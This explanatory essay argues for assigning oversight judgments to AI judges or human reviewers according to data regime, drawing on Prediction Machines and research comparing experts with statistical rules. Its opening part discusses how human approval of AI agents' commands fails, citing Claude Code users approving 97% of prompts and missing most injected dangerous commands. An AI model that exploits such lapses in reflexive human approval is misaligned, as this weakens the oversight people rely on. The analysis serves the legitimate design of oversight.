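# Dividing judgment between AI systems and human overseers by data regime

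## Prediction, oversight and the four data regimes

Oversight of AI means judging whether something an AI system has written, or is about to do, is acceptable. The overseer may be a person or a second AI model, called an AI judge. AI judges are faster and cheaper than people, but both make mistakes, so any organisation that relies on AI has to decide which judgments to assign to each. One proposal from economics is to decide by the data regime of each class of judgments, which is the state of the evidence behind it: how many past cases with a known right answer exist, how closely they resemble the new case, and how they came to be recorded.

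A company uses one AI model to answer customers' questions and another, an agent, to maintain its software by running commands. Four items are waiting for review, and the company has to decide who should judge each one. The first is an answer about a refund, and the company's auditors have checked several thousand like it against the written policy. The second tells a customer whether a cleaning product is safe to use near a home oxygen machine, and staff have checked perhaps a dozen such answers. The third is a request from the agent to send an instruction through a payment service that the company connected yesterday, and nobody has reviewed any of the agent's actions on that service yet. The fourth is a request from the agent to delete a folder of old files. Engineers approved nearly all of the tens of thousands of similar requests in the log, but they were busy with something else when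 they did.

Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) give some reason to doubt that a person should judge every dangerous action. Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write software and run commands, and its users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one prompt partway through each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and an automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts.

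Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The 89% also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the figure is of little use without the false-alarm rate. People already recognise the danger of a clearly dangerous command, so it is more like the refund answer than the new payment service. The testers' low score probably reflects attention more than ability, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the model presents for approval. Still, requiring a person's approval does not guarantee careful judgment.

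### Prediction and valuation

The proposal to divide work by data comes from *Prediction Machines* (2018), a business book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap. They define prediction as "the process of filling in missing information", which includes more than forecasting. For example, a bank that guesses whether a card payment is fraudulent is predicting something that is already true or false. In the queue, the missing facts are whether the refund answer matches the policy and whether anyone still needs the files in the folder.

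A prediction alone is not enough to decide what to do. *The Value of Judgment* explains that the chance of rain is of no use to someone who does not know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Saying how good or bad each result would be is a separate task called valuation. The three economists call it "judgment", which is an awkward choice because psychologists use "expert judgment" for predictions that a person makes in their head.

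The same authors give the distinction a formal shape in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). A decision maker picks an action *x* without knowing the true state of the world, *θ*. A signal *s* arrives, and the best action is the one that maximises

∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ* | *s*).

Here prediction supplies *F*(*θ* | *s*), the probability of each state *θ* given the signal *s*, and valuation supplies *u*(*x*, *θ*), the payoff from taking action *x* in state *θ*. Agrawal and his co-authors treat finding *u* as work that takes time and effort, whereas textbook decision theory takes it as given. In their example, a bank refuses a card payment if it is sure the payment is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it has to know what it loses by refusing an honest customer and what it loses by paying a thief.

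An oversight verdict has the same two parts. Suppose blocking a harmless command causes a loss of 1 unit through delay, approving a harmful one causes a loss of *L* units, and *p* is the probability of harm. Approving has an expected loss of *pL* and blocking has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the overseer should block whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). If the command touches a customer database and *L* is 99, the threshold is 1%. If it touches a scratch file and *L* is 2, the threshold is 33%. A command with a 5% chance of harm should be blocked in the first case and approved in the second, though the prediction is identical. Two reviewers who agree on the facts may still reach different verdicts because they weigh the losses differently.

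The economists assume that a machine cannot do the valuing, because only people have the preferences in question, and in 2019 they saw no way for an AI to work out a person's payoffs beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Agrawal took the same position in an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025). This is reasonable as a claim about whose preferences should count, but too strong if it means that a person must look at each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, point out that where people can specify payoffs in advance, a single human judgment of value can cover many cases. Anthropic did roughly this when it reviewed real coding sessions. It set a scale of harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a live database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), and had a model place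 each session on it.

A machine can also try to predict what a person would say about a case. According to Kalle Bylin's notes on *Prediction Machines* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider this in the book and reply that valuation tends to matter most in rare situations, where the machine has too few examples of human choices to learn from. That may be right, but it makes the need for human valuation depend on the supply of data, so the valuation half of a verdict has a data regime too.

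### Describing the evidence

Four terms from statistics make it possible to say what state the evidence is in.

Outcome data are past cases for which somebody later established the right answer, such as the refund answers that auditors compared with the policy. The log of deletion requests is not yet outcome data, because it records what engineers clicked and nobody has checked whether the files mattered.

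Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 500 of its refund answers. If about 400 of them are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level, and if only 300 are, it is overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help a reviewer choose which answers to open. If 95% of its answers are correct and it gives every one 95% confidence, the reviewer can't tell from the scores which answers are more likely to be wrong.

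Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now handles. An AI judge that learned to check answers about clothing refunds faces a shift when the company starts selling flights. Gans argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that public test scores raise the same problem, because a benchmark scores a system on a single mix of tasks while every organisation has its own mix. A system with a good average can therefore fail on the tasks that one company uses most.

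The data-generating process is the chain of causes, choices and measurements that produced the recorded data. In Claude Code, for example, users approve 97% of permission prompts, many probably by reflex. About half of the people who use the tool from the command line have written rules that let some commands through without a prompt, so those commands never enter the record of human decisions. A model trained on this record to imitate approvals would learn more about people's habits than about which commands are dangerous.

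### Who is supposed to do better, and where

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb set out their classification in the book's sixth chapter, *The New Division of Labor*. They take three categories from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary: known knowns, where data is plentiful; known unknowns, where it is sparse; and unknown unknowns, where it is absent. They add a fourth, unknown knowns, where the data is misleading.

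With known knowns, the data are plentiful and resemble the case at hand, as they do for the refund answer. The authors expect the machine to do better than people here, because it has enough examples to find reliable patterns and its answer does not change with the wording of the question, as people's answers do. Bylin's notes include one of the book's examples, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, 84% of physicians chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive the first month, but only 50% did when told that 10% die in that month. Seventy years of research comparing experts with statistical rules mostly supports the authors' view of this regime.

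Known unknowns are judgments for which people know the data are sparse, such as the answer about the oxygen machine. The authors assign these to humans because people are sometimes very good at predicting from little data, as when they recognise a face after one meeting. They also suggest "prediction by exception", in which the machine handles common cases and calls for a person when its confidence in a rare case is low.

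Nobody has data on an unknown unknown, because nothing like it has happened before. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, US Air Force officer Steven Fino connects this regime with the "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for an event that past experience gave no reason to expect. The agent's first instruction to the new payment service is a modest example. *Prediction Machines* argues that people and machines both predict badly here, so it does not assign this regime to humans.

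Of the four regimes, unknown knowns are the authors' own addition. Here the data are plentiful and the model is confident, but its answer is badly wrong because it has no representation of how the data arose. Hotels fill up when prices are high, for instance, so a naive model might predict that raising prices sells rooms. A person who knows about the tourist season would not make that mistake, so the authors expect humans to do better in this regime. The deletion request in the queue is another example, because an engineer who remembers how people click through prompts will give the long record of approvals little weight. Prediction by exception doesn't catch these errors, since it relies on the model having low confidence when it is wrong.

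Goldfarb and Lindsay later applied these ideas to the armed forces and added a second dimension, the difficulty of the valuation. Where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, they expect automation. Where data are plentiful but goals are contested, as in intelligence work, people and machines need to work together. Clear goals with sparse data are hazardous because a machine given a precise goal will act on poor predictions. Their example is a weapon that fires on the wrong target. They see a human advantage where data are sparse and valuation is difficult, as in strategy and command.

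That last conclusion does not establish that a person facing something new will predict more accurately than a model. They write of a "comparative advantage", and in economics a party can have a comparative advantage at a task while being worse at it than the other party, as long as the gap is smaller than at other tasks. Their case for people in command also depends on valuation, not just prediction.

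### From single-task models to general ones

The three economists had in mind models that each did one job. Fino notes that they call such tools "point solutions". Their paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes one program that finds the relevant clauses in contracts, another that predicts how a court would classify income for tax, and a third that suggests short replies to emails. The data regime for such a tool is fairly easy to establish by counting the past cases in the training set and comparing them with the new one.

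Language models have made it harder to tell how much data there is. In a conversation published by UX Magazine, one of the book's authors conceded that in 2017 and 2018 they had not foreseen what prediction could do with language. The three have kept their basic view, and in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024) they argue that the new systems still depend on relevant data and on people's valuations. Even if they are right, outcome data for a class of judgments can now be sparse while the model's relevant training data is not. The company has only a dozen checked answers about oxygen machines, but the model that wrote the answer learned from an enormous body of text, which very likely included a good deal about oxygen and fire.

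A general model can also be in several regimes at once. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans observes that such a system can be excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that differs by a few words. He represents the right answers across neighbouring tasks as a jagged random line. The AI model has the line's height at scattered points and estimates the rest as well as possible. Uncertainty is zero at a known point and grows towards the middle of each gap. For this kind of line, a gap twice as long has twice the variance at its midpoint. Users, however, usually see only an overall measure of quality, so they cannot tell from it whether their question falls near a known point or in the middle of a gap. An overseer therefore has to establish the regime for each class of case and cannot infer it from the model's name or general reputation.

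The case for keeping people in the queue, as far as it rests on prediction, then comes down to three claims:

- People predict better than models when outcome data are sparse.
- People predict better than models in novel situations.
- People predict better than models when they know how the data were produced and the model does not take account of it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make the first and the third. The second goes beyond their work, though it is probably the one most people would find obvious. All three compare a person working alone with a model working alone, but few real queues are handled that way. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, treat the AI's prediction as one input that people combine with their own checks and with other models, and they show that the most accurate AI is then generally not the most valuable to train. A person who would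 be less accurate than the model on every item in the queue might still have information about one of them that the model lacks.

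## Plentiful outcome data: why statistical rules beat expert judgment

The refund answer, with its thousands of audited precedents, is the kind of case that *Prediction Machines* assigns to the machine. Researchers have tested that idea since the 1920s, usually by comparing experts' judgments with a clerk's tally or a regression equation, which multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. These methods mostly matched or outperformed psychiatrists, doctors, loan officers and parole interviewers.

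### Meehl's question

The modern debate began with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl. He asked whether expert judgment, which he called clinical, or statistical prediction is more accurate when both use the same facts. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule converts the facts into a prediction, and past cases show how often such predictions come true. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that this comparison applies only when the possible answers form a short list, such as whether a parolee will commit another crime, and somebody records the facts in a form that a rule can use. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

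He was also asking only how to combine facts, and people may still gather them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, note that a formula can use a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn" like any other fact. A psychologist can also interpret a precise test score by intuition.

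*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main conditions for a fair comparison between an expert and a statistical rule. Both must have the same data, and the rule must not benefit from flukes in the cases used to build it. Researchers usually meet the second condition by testing the rule on new cases. Meehl's book gives an example of why this matters, a crude index that researchers built to predict the progress of social-work clients. The index's correlation with the clients' actual progress (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.62 in the cases used to build it and 0.52 in 47 new ones.

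A comparison can also be unfair if one side may skip the hard cases. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the behaviour of Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 facts were in each man's favour. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's summary of the results. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. But the psychiatrists could call a case doubtful, while the count had to classify every man, so even their small lead on successes may be partly due to skipping hard cases.

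Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the experts' or better, and a later critic showed that the exception rested on a statistical error and was a tie. Meehl was still careful about generalising, because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness, and some had not tested their equations on new cases.

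### What happened when experts and formulas saw the same facts

Later studies met his conditions better. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science* by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, describes several of these studies and remains the standard short statement of the case for formulas.

In one of these studies, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a rule for telling psychosis, in which a patient loses touch with reality, from neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. Clinicians made this distinction using the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that scores patients on separate scales. Goldberg's rule adds the scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. On 861 new profiles, the rule matched the patient's psychiatric diagnosis 70% of the time. The 29 judges who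 read the same profiles averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. Because the diagnoses were themselves expert judgments, these percentages measure agreement with other experts. They would be stronger evidence if the test had been a later event, such as a relapse.

Leli and Filskov (1984) compared clinicians with a formula at detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. The formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Using the same results, experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly and inexperienced clinicians 63%.

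In a 1972 study, Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly but reliably. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but combined it poorly. The social-work study in Meehl's book had the same result. The readers who rated each client's circumstances supplied everything the index needed, yet their own forecasts from the same interviews were no better than chance, and they disagreed with one another.

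### The two meta-analyses

A handful of striking studies could be a biased selection, so William Grove and four colleagues collected every comparison on health or human behaviour they could find in English since the 1920s. Grove and Meehl summarised the results in 1996, and the full report followed in 2000. The collection has 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure and football games. The researchers converted every result to a common scale and treated a difference of less than 0.1 as a tie. On that scale, 0.1 is roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

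By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties, and 8 (6%) favoured the expert. The final report has almost the same split and puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Neither years of training nor experience with the task made any real difference to how well the experts did against the formula.

Grove and his colleagues had hoped that the eight exceptions would point to a field where experts do better, but the exceptions shared no subject or type of expert. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and extra information. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the facts used in the formula plus others, and the formula never had more information than the expert. When an expert with extra facts beat the formula, the reason may have been the facts themselves rather than the expert's skill in combining them.

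Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners and compared them with statistical methods in the strict sense. They found 67 studies covering 56 years. In their most rigorous sample of 48 comparisons, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even, and 10% favoured the clinician. The accuracy of both clinicians and statistical methods varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

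Statistical rules therefore do better than experts about half the time, do about as well in most other cases and seldom do worse, so saying that they "beat experts" is a slight exaggeration. When the two perform about equally well, the rule can still save money. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision in a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

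### Why formulas combine facts better

Grove and Meehl argue that statistical rules beat expert judgment because people do not give each fact the weight it deserves and do not apply their own weights consistently from one case to the next. No one expects a supermarket clerk to estimate the total by glancing at the trolley. A psychologist who reads a profile with eleven scores is doing much the same thing, without being told how much each score should count.

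Psychologists separate these two weaknesses with the lens model, which treats the recorded facts as a lens through which a judge sees the outcome. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same facts: one that best predicts the outcome, and one that best reproduces the judge's own predictions. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

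Each symbol is a correlation:

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcomes. It is low when the outcome depends on things nobody has recorded.
- *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's predictions. It is 1 for a judge who weighs the facts identically every time and uses nothing else.
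- *G* is how closely the two weighted sums agree, and so how good the judge's weights are.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a combination of facts that matters only when they occur together.

Suppose a parole interviewer has *R*ₑ = 0.6, *G* = 0.8, *R*ₛ = 0.75 and *C* = 0. The interviewer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36. A weighted sum that imitates the interviewer has the same imperfect weights but applies them consistently, so *R*ₛ drops out and accuracy rises to *G* · *R*ₑ = 0.48. A formula fitted directly to the outcomes would reach 0.6. Inconsistency therefore lowers the interviewer's accuracy by 0.12, and poor weights lower it by another 0.12.

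A judge can be more accurate than the weighted sum that imitates them only if *C* is large enough to make up for the judge's inconsistency. In this example, *C* would have to exceed about 0.23. According to Dawes and colleagues, researchers consistently find that the part of people's judgments that a weighted sum does not capture, where intuition and the reading of subtle patterns ought to appear, is unrelated to accuracy. *C* is therefore close to zero in these tasks.

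In 1970, Goldberg built an equation to imitate each of 29 clinicians, using only that clinician's own ratings and no information about the true diagnoses. Every equation matched the diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. Fifteen studies on a variety of tasks have since found the same result, though the improvement is usually small. Grove and Meehl warn against taking this as evidence of the clinicians' hidden wisdom, because equations with randomly chosen weights do about as well as those modeled on clinicians.

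Most experts don't find out how their predictions turned out, or they find out long afterwards and only for some cases. A formula's builders take its weights from recorded outcomes. Feedback would presumably help experts learn better weights, but feedback alone does not make them as accurate as a formula. Some of Goldberg's judges learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each answer and still fell well short of a simple equation. Across the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, feedback sometimes brought weaker clinicians up to the level of better ones, but it did not take the better ones past the formula.

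Experts also have little sense of when they are right. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies covering a total of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of only 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. A supervisor who trusted clinicians only when they felt sure would gain very little accuracy.

Chance events put experts at a further disadvantage. A parolee's future may depend on which old friends he meets in his first days out of prison, and nobody can know that at the hearing. An interviewer who builds a story about his life has to guess how such encounters will turn out. Past outcomes already include the effects of luck, so a formula fitted to them makes suitably cautious predictions.

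### Objections to the contest

One objection is that the researchers chose unnatural tasks. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi compares this research with experiments in which people judge very well using quick rules of thumb. Those experiments present problems as people normally meet them, and Shalizi suspects that the studies comparing experts with formulas may not. He writes that he would want a representative sample of real cases, with experts judging them in their normal way.

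Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which John Carroll and his co-workers followed prisoners whom Pennsylvania's parole interviewers had seen in 1977 and 1978 as part of their normal work. The parole board made 743 final decisions and granted parole in 85% of them. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed in some way. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations reached 0.22, which is still weak. The interviewers had some success predicting how serious any new crimes would be (0.27), but past heroin use alone was a better predictor (0.45).

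The study has a flaw that favours the formula. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case, so the men whom interviewers considered most dangerous mostly stayed in prison, where nobody could observe whether they would have failed. But 85% were released, so this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Grove and Meehl add that many researchers in this field, including Meehl, started out hoping to find that clinicians did better.

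Most of these studies gave the expert more information than the formula, sometimes including an interview, so it is wrong to say in general that the experts lacked the information they would normally have. The complaint has more merit in medicine, where a doctor with only a written summary can't see that the patient is grey and sweating, and it fits several of the exceptions in which doctors beat the formula. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and medical history. They reply that anything valid the specialist noticed could become an input to a better formula, and that the next version, APACHE-III, did outperform doctors at predicting survival. This is a good argument for improving formulas, but it is less help to a hospital that has only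 the old one, where the doctor at the bedside is the better predictor.

Recht makes a more radical criticism, which is that Meehl's rules decide the winner in advance. Put all cases with the same recorded facts *x* into one group, and let *q* be the share of that group in which the event happens. If the forecaster gives everyone in the group the prediction *p*, and *S*(*p*, *y*) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), the group's average penalty is

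*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

This expression contains nothing about any individual, so the best *p* depends only on *q* and the choice of penalty. With the squared error (*p* − *y*)², the best prediction is *q*. If 4% of refund answers with a certain set of features turn out to be wrong, the best forecast for each is 4%, and thinking more about a particular answer can't improve the average score unless it brings in a new fact. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the result that, once everyone agrees to score by averages, a statistical rule gives the best possible score.

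The algebra is correct, but it doesn't fully justify the word "rigged." It shows that nobody with the same facts can beat the true rates. A real formula has only estimates of those rates, which may be bad when there are few past cases. In most of the studies, the experts also had extra facts, so they could have beaten the formula but seldom did. The algebra does explain why plentiful data matters so much. With thousands of similar past cases, the estimated rates come close to the true ones, so an expert with the same facts can add little.

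Recht also doubts that averages are the right standard, since the person affected by a decision cares about one case. Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment in which a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has a single loaded chamber out of six, and the other has five. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant because there will be only one shot. This deals with the prediction but not with Recht's further point that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, which is a question of valuation.

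*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) objects that the psychologists compared point predictions, such as ill or not ill, which reveal little about how well either side estimates probabilities. A higher hit rate therefore does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of illness at 5% and a formula puts it at 40%. Both classify the patient as "probably not ill", and both score a hit if the patient turns out to be healthy. But if treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, the formula's estimate would justify treating the patient and the doctor's would not.

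Research on diagnosis suggests this is a practical problem. *A systematic review of studies comparing diagnostic clinical prediction rules with clinical judgment* (2015) covers 46 comparisons from 31 studies of 13 medical conditions. The rules rarely outperformed the doctors. A rule missed fewer sick patients in only two comparisons, and in both it also classified more people as having the disease. The reviewers think most differences arose because doctors and rules used different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

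The main finding still holds for tasks like checking refund answers, where there are few possible verdicts, the facts are in the text, and the company cares about thousands of cases. But a fair comparison should count misses and false alarms separately and weight each by the harm it causes.

### Whether an AI judge is a statistical rule

The 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl calls a procedure actuarial only if it is automatic, meaning that someone has fixed it in advance, and also rests on measured relations between the data and the outcome. An AI judge doesn't meet this definition just by being a computer program, so the evidence for formulas isn't enough to justify replacing the human reviewer with one. Grove and Meehl make the same point about software: "All actuarial procedures are mechanical", but not all mechanical procedures are actuarial. Suppose a psychologist writes a paragraph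 of interpretation for each pattern of test scores, and a program prints the matching paragraph. The program is automatic, but its printout is still the psychologist's opinion if nobody has checked whether the paragraphs are true of the patients.

A language model's verdict on a refund answer may meet neither requirement. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same answer might pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon. The company can reduce this variation by fixing the model version, instructions and settings, which makes the procedure more nearly automatic. It would still need to establish that the verdicts are linked to outcomes.

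Recht writes that the methods Meehl called actuarial became known as machine learning and are now called AI. Developers do build language models with these statistical methods, but the outcomes used in training were mostly the next word in a text or a human rater's preference. Those outcomes don't show the company how often the verdict "this answer matches our policy" agrees with what an auditor would find. Until somebody measures that, the verdict is an automated expert opinion. It may be excellent, but the seventy years of studies are not evidence that it is.

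An AI judge trained on human ratings resembles the equations that imitated Goldberg's clinicians. The lens model suggests that it may do better than the raters because it is more consistent, but that it will keep any errors in their weights. If the raters overvalued polite, confident answers, the AI judge will probably overvalue them too, and more consistently.

The company can decide this for refunds because it has the outcome data. Suppose it runs the AI judge on 5,000 answers that auditors have already checked, 250 of which were wrong. The judge flags 200 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 4,750 correct ones. An answer it flags then has a 68% chance of being wrong (200 out of 295), and an answer it passes has about a 1% chance (50 out of 4,705). With these figures, the verdict becomes a statistical prediction in Meehl's sense. If sending a wrong answer costs the company twenty times as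 much as delaying a correct one, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 5%, so the company can send the answers the judge passes and hold the ones it flags.

Meehl's condition about fresh cases applies here too. If staff adjusted the judge's instructions until it did well on those 5,000 answers, they need different answers to measure its true error rates. Changing the model version or the instructions also creates a new rule, so the old error rates may no longer apply.

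The company could go further and copy Einhorn by asking the AI judge to rate separate features of each answer, such as whether the amount is right, whether the deadline is right and whether the answer cites the correct clause. It would then fit a formula that combines those ratings to predict the auditors' findings. With several thousand audited answers, the company could easily test whether the formula beats the model's overall verdict.

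Human reviewers need the same test. Meehl insisted that when clinicians claim to see something special in a case, somebody should count how often such claims prove correct. If a company hasn't measured the accuracy of its reviewers or its AI judge, it has two sets of expert opinions, and the research on formulas gives it no reason to prefer either.

A dozen checked answers about oxygen machines are too few to estimate the AI judge's error rate precisely. Even if the judge had been right about all twelve, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

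## Sparse data: what prior knowledge is worth

The twelve answers that set a loose limit on one error rate would be useless for fitting a formula that combines ratings of ten features of each answer. Whether data are sparse therefore depends on how many numbers are to be estimated from them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, puts the requirement as high as 15 or 20 cases per feature, which would mean 150 to 200 checked answers for ten features. With fewer, fitted weights tend to do worse on new cases than equal weights. A large dataset can also be sparse by this standard. Measuring 20,000 genes in each of 300 patients gives six million measurements, but far too few patients to fit a weight for each gene.

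Having few cases is a different problem from facing a new situation. In *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) picture the evidence as a table with a row for each past case and a column for each recorded fact. They distinguish a shortage of rows from missing columns and from "drift", in which the relation between facts and outcomes changes over time. They call the shortage of rows "the 8 billion problem", presumably after the number of people alive, because the world can supply only so many examples. More rows would solve this problem, so if staff checked another 500 answers about oxygen machines, the company would know a good deal about the next one. But the company might still learn little about the payment service it connected yesterday from another 500 checks of the agent's old actions.

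### Why a biased rule can predict better

With few cases, a rule that is known to be slightly wrong can predict better than a formula that could in principle be exactly right. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain this with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a thousand companies each fit the same type of formula to their own random sample of checked answers. Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of their formulas. Variance is how much the formulas differ from one another because the samples differ. Noise is the unpredictability that would remain even if someone knew the true pattern.

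Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted their samples better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. They then invented a temperature pattern that followed a degree-3 curve and added noise. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could reproduce the pattern, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise in each sample.

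The same reasoning gives a rough answer to how much data a formula needs. Suppose staff score the safety of each oxygen answer from 0 to 10, and the company wants to predict that score from *p* features, such as whether the answer mentions ventilation. It has *n* scored answers, and the noise has variance *σ*². If the formula has the right form and *n* is well above *p*, having to estimate the weights adds a squared error of about

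*σ*² · *p*/*n*.

The alternative is a fixed rule of thumb that counts how many of the features are present and reads a score off a chart. It has no weights to estimate, so it adds no variance, but its weights are not the best ones and this adds a constant squared error *b*². The fitted formula overtakes the rule when

*n* > *p* · *σ*²/*b*².

With ten features, noise of about 2 points either way (*σ*² = 4) and *b*² = 0.2, the crossing comes at 200 answers.

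| Scored answers | Error added by fitting ten weights | Error added by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At twelve answers the approximation breaks down and makes the formula look better than it is, because a formula with nearly as many weights as cases can fit almost anything. These figures are invented, but the company can also use the inequality to see what would change the amount of data needed before the formula becomes more accurate than the rule of thumb. Doubling either the number of features or the variance of the noise doubles that amount. A better rule of thumb also raises it, because there is less error left for the formula to remove.

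### Equal weights and single clues

Dawes had evidence that crude rules do well in practice. He called a formula "improper" if nobody had fitted its weights to outcomes. The simplest kind puts every fact on a common scale and adds them up. The table shows four of the comparisons in his article. Each figure is a correlation with the outcome, and the last column is for fitted formulas on cases not used to fit them.

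| Prediction | Cases | Facts | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitting won clearly with 78 cases per fact but lost slightly with nine. It also lost on the staff ratings, for which Dawes had estimated the weights from half the students, or about 18 cases per fact. The judges came last every time, although their figure for the staff ratings comes from only 23 students.

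Equal weights do well because the exact weights matter less than one would expect. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated facts on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different fact. It matters more to choose relevant facts and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought that people, like Einhorn's pathologists, were good at this and bad only at adding up the results.

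His oddest example needed no fitting. A researcher in Missouri had one partner in each of 42 couples record how often they made love and how often they argued. Only two of the 30 couples who said they were happy argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

In the 1970s, Denver's police used the same method to choose which bullet to carry, a decision for which there was little prospect of good outcome data. The public argument had been about particular bullets, with politicians making technical judgments and ballistics experts making political ones. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The winning bullet stopped an attacker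 more reliably than the old one and was less likely to injure bystanders, and the city council accepted it. People supplied the values and the ratings, but nobody had to judge a bullet overall.

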